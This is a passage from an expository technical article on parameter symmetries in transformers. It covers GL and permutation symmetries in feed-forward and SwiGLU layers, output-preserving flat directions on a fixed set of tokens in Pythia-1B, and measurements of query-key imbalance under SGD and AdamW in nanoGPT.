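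Most of the apparent disagreement between the retrained layers was therefore a difference in coordinates, mainly a rotation. But when Tran and colleagues reset and retrained every layer, they found a low-loss line only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or three of the larger text datasets, though they note that their alignment may not have been the best possible one.

### Feed-forward layers

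The feed-forward layers between a transformer's attention layers each apply a matrix, a coordinate-wise activation and a second matrix. With the common GELU activation, the only GL transformations of the hidden units that leave the layer's function unchanged are permutations, so GL symmetry gives no reason to treat the individual units as an arbitrary choice of basis.

Many recent models use a gated version called SwiGLU:

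W_down [ σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The path through W_up is linear once the gate is fixed, so one can multiply row i of W_up by any nonzero number and divide column i of W_down by it. But each unit has its own gate, which prevents mixing.

Feed-forward layers can still have many flat directions on a limited set of inputs. Suppose a layer has h hidden units and we only need to preserve its output on k tokens, with k smaller than h. If the activations of some k units on these tokens form an invertible k by k matrix, we can change the other h − k units in any way and restore the old outputs by solving a linear system for the output weights of those k units. Zhao and colleagues show that this gives a symmetry with (h − k)(m + n) dimensions. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, 2,048 outputs, 8,192 hidden units and 16 tokens, this is about 33.5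 million dimensions, nearly as many as the layer has weights. The output on other tokens generally changes, and the construction stops working once k reaches h.

They also trained a network to find such changes in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model. This network altered one unit's input weights in a feed-forward layer and adjusted other units' output weights to compensate on a fixed passage of 16 tokens. The selected weights moved by only about 0.07%, but the model's outputs on that passage changed about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size, and 49 times less than without the compensation. An attention head's GL symmetry, by contrast, preserves the outputs on every text.

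### Measurements in trained transformers

The symmetries create flat directions at every critical point of a transformer's loss, but there seem to be few measurements of these directions in trained models. Most published figures for large models are counts like the ones above, which can be calculated from the architecture alone.

Morrow tracked the symmetry directions while nanoGPT, a small open-source transformer, was trained on Shakespeare's text. Under gradient flow, each attention head conserves W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T, the counterpart of the imbalance D. Over 5,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, the size of this matrix stayed nearly constant without weight decay and slowly shrank with it. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the matrix changed substantially, and its trace rose in some heads and fell in others, especially in the first layer.

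Morrow also measured how much of each optimiser step lay along the symmetry directions. For a random step, about 1/(2H) of the squared length would lie along them. The share was far lower for stochastic gradient descent, as expected, because gradients are perpendicular to orbits. For AdamW, it was close to that of a random step in some heads.

This movement along the orbits did no visible harm. In another run, Morrow interrupted AdamW every 200 steps and replaced each head's query and key matrices with balanced ones that had the same product, and the loss curve barely changed. AdamW also reduced the loss more than stochastic gradient descent did, so wasted movement along the orbits is a poor guide to which optimiser works better. These results come from representative runs of one small model, and Morrow tracked the query-key symmetry but did not map the critical points around it.
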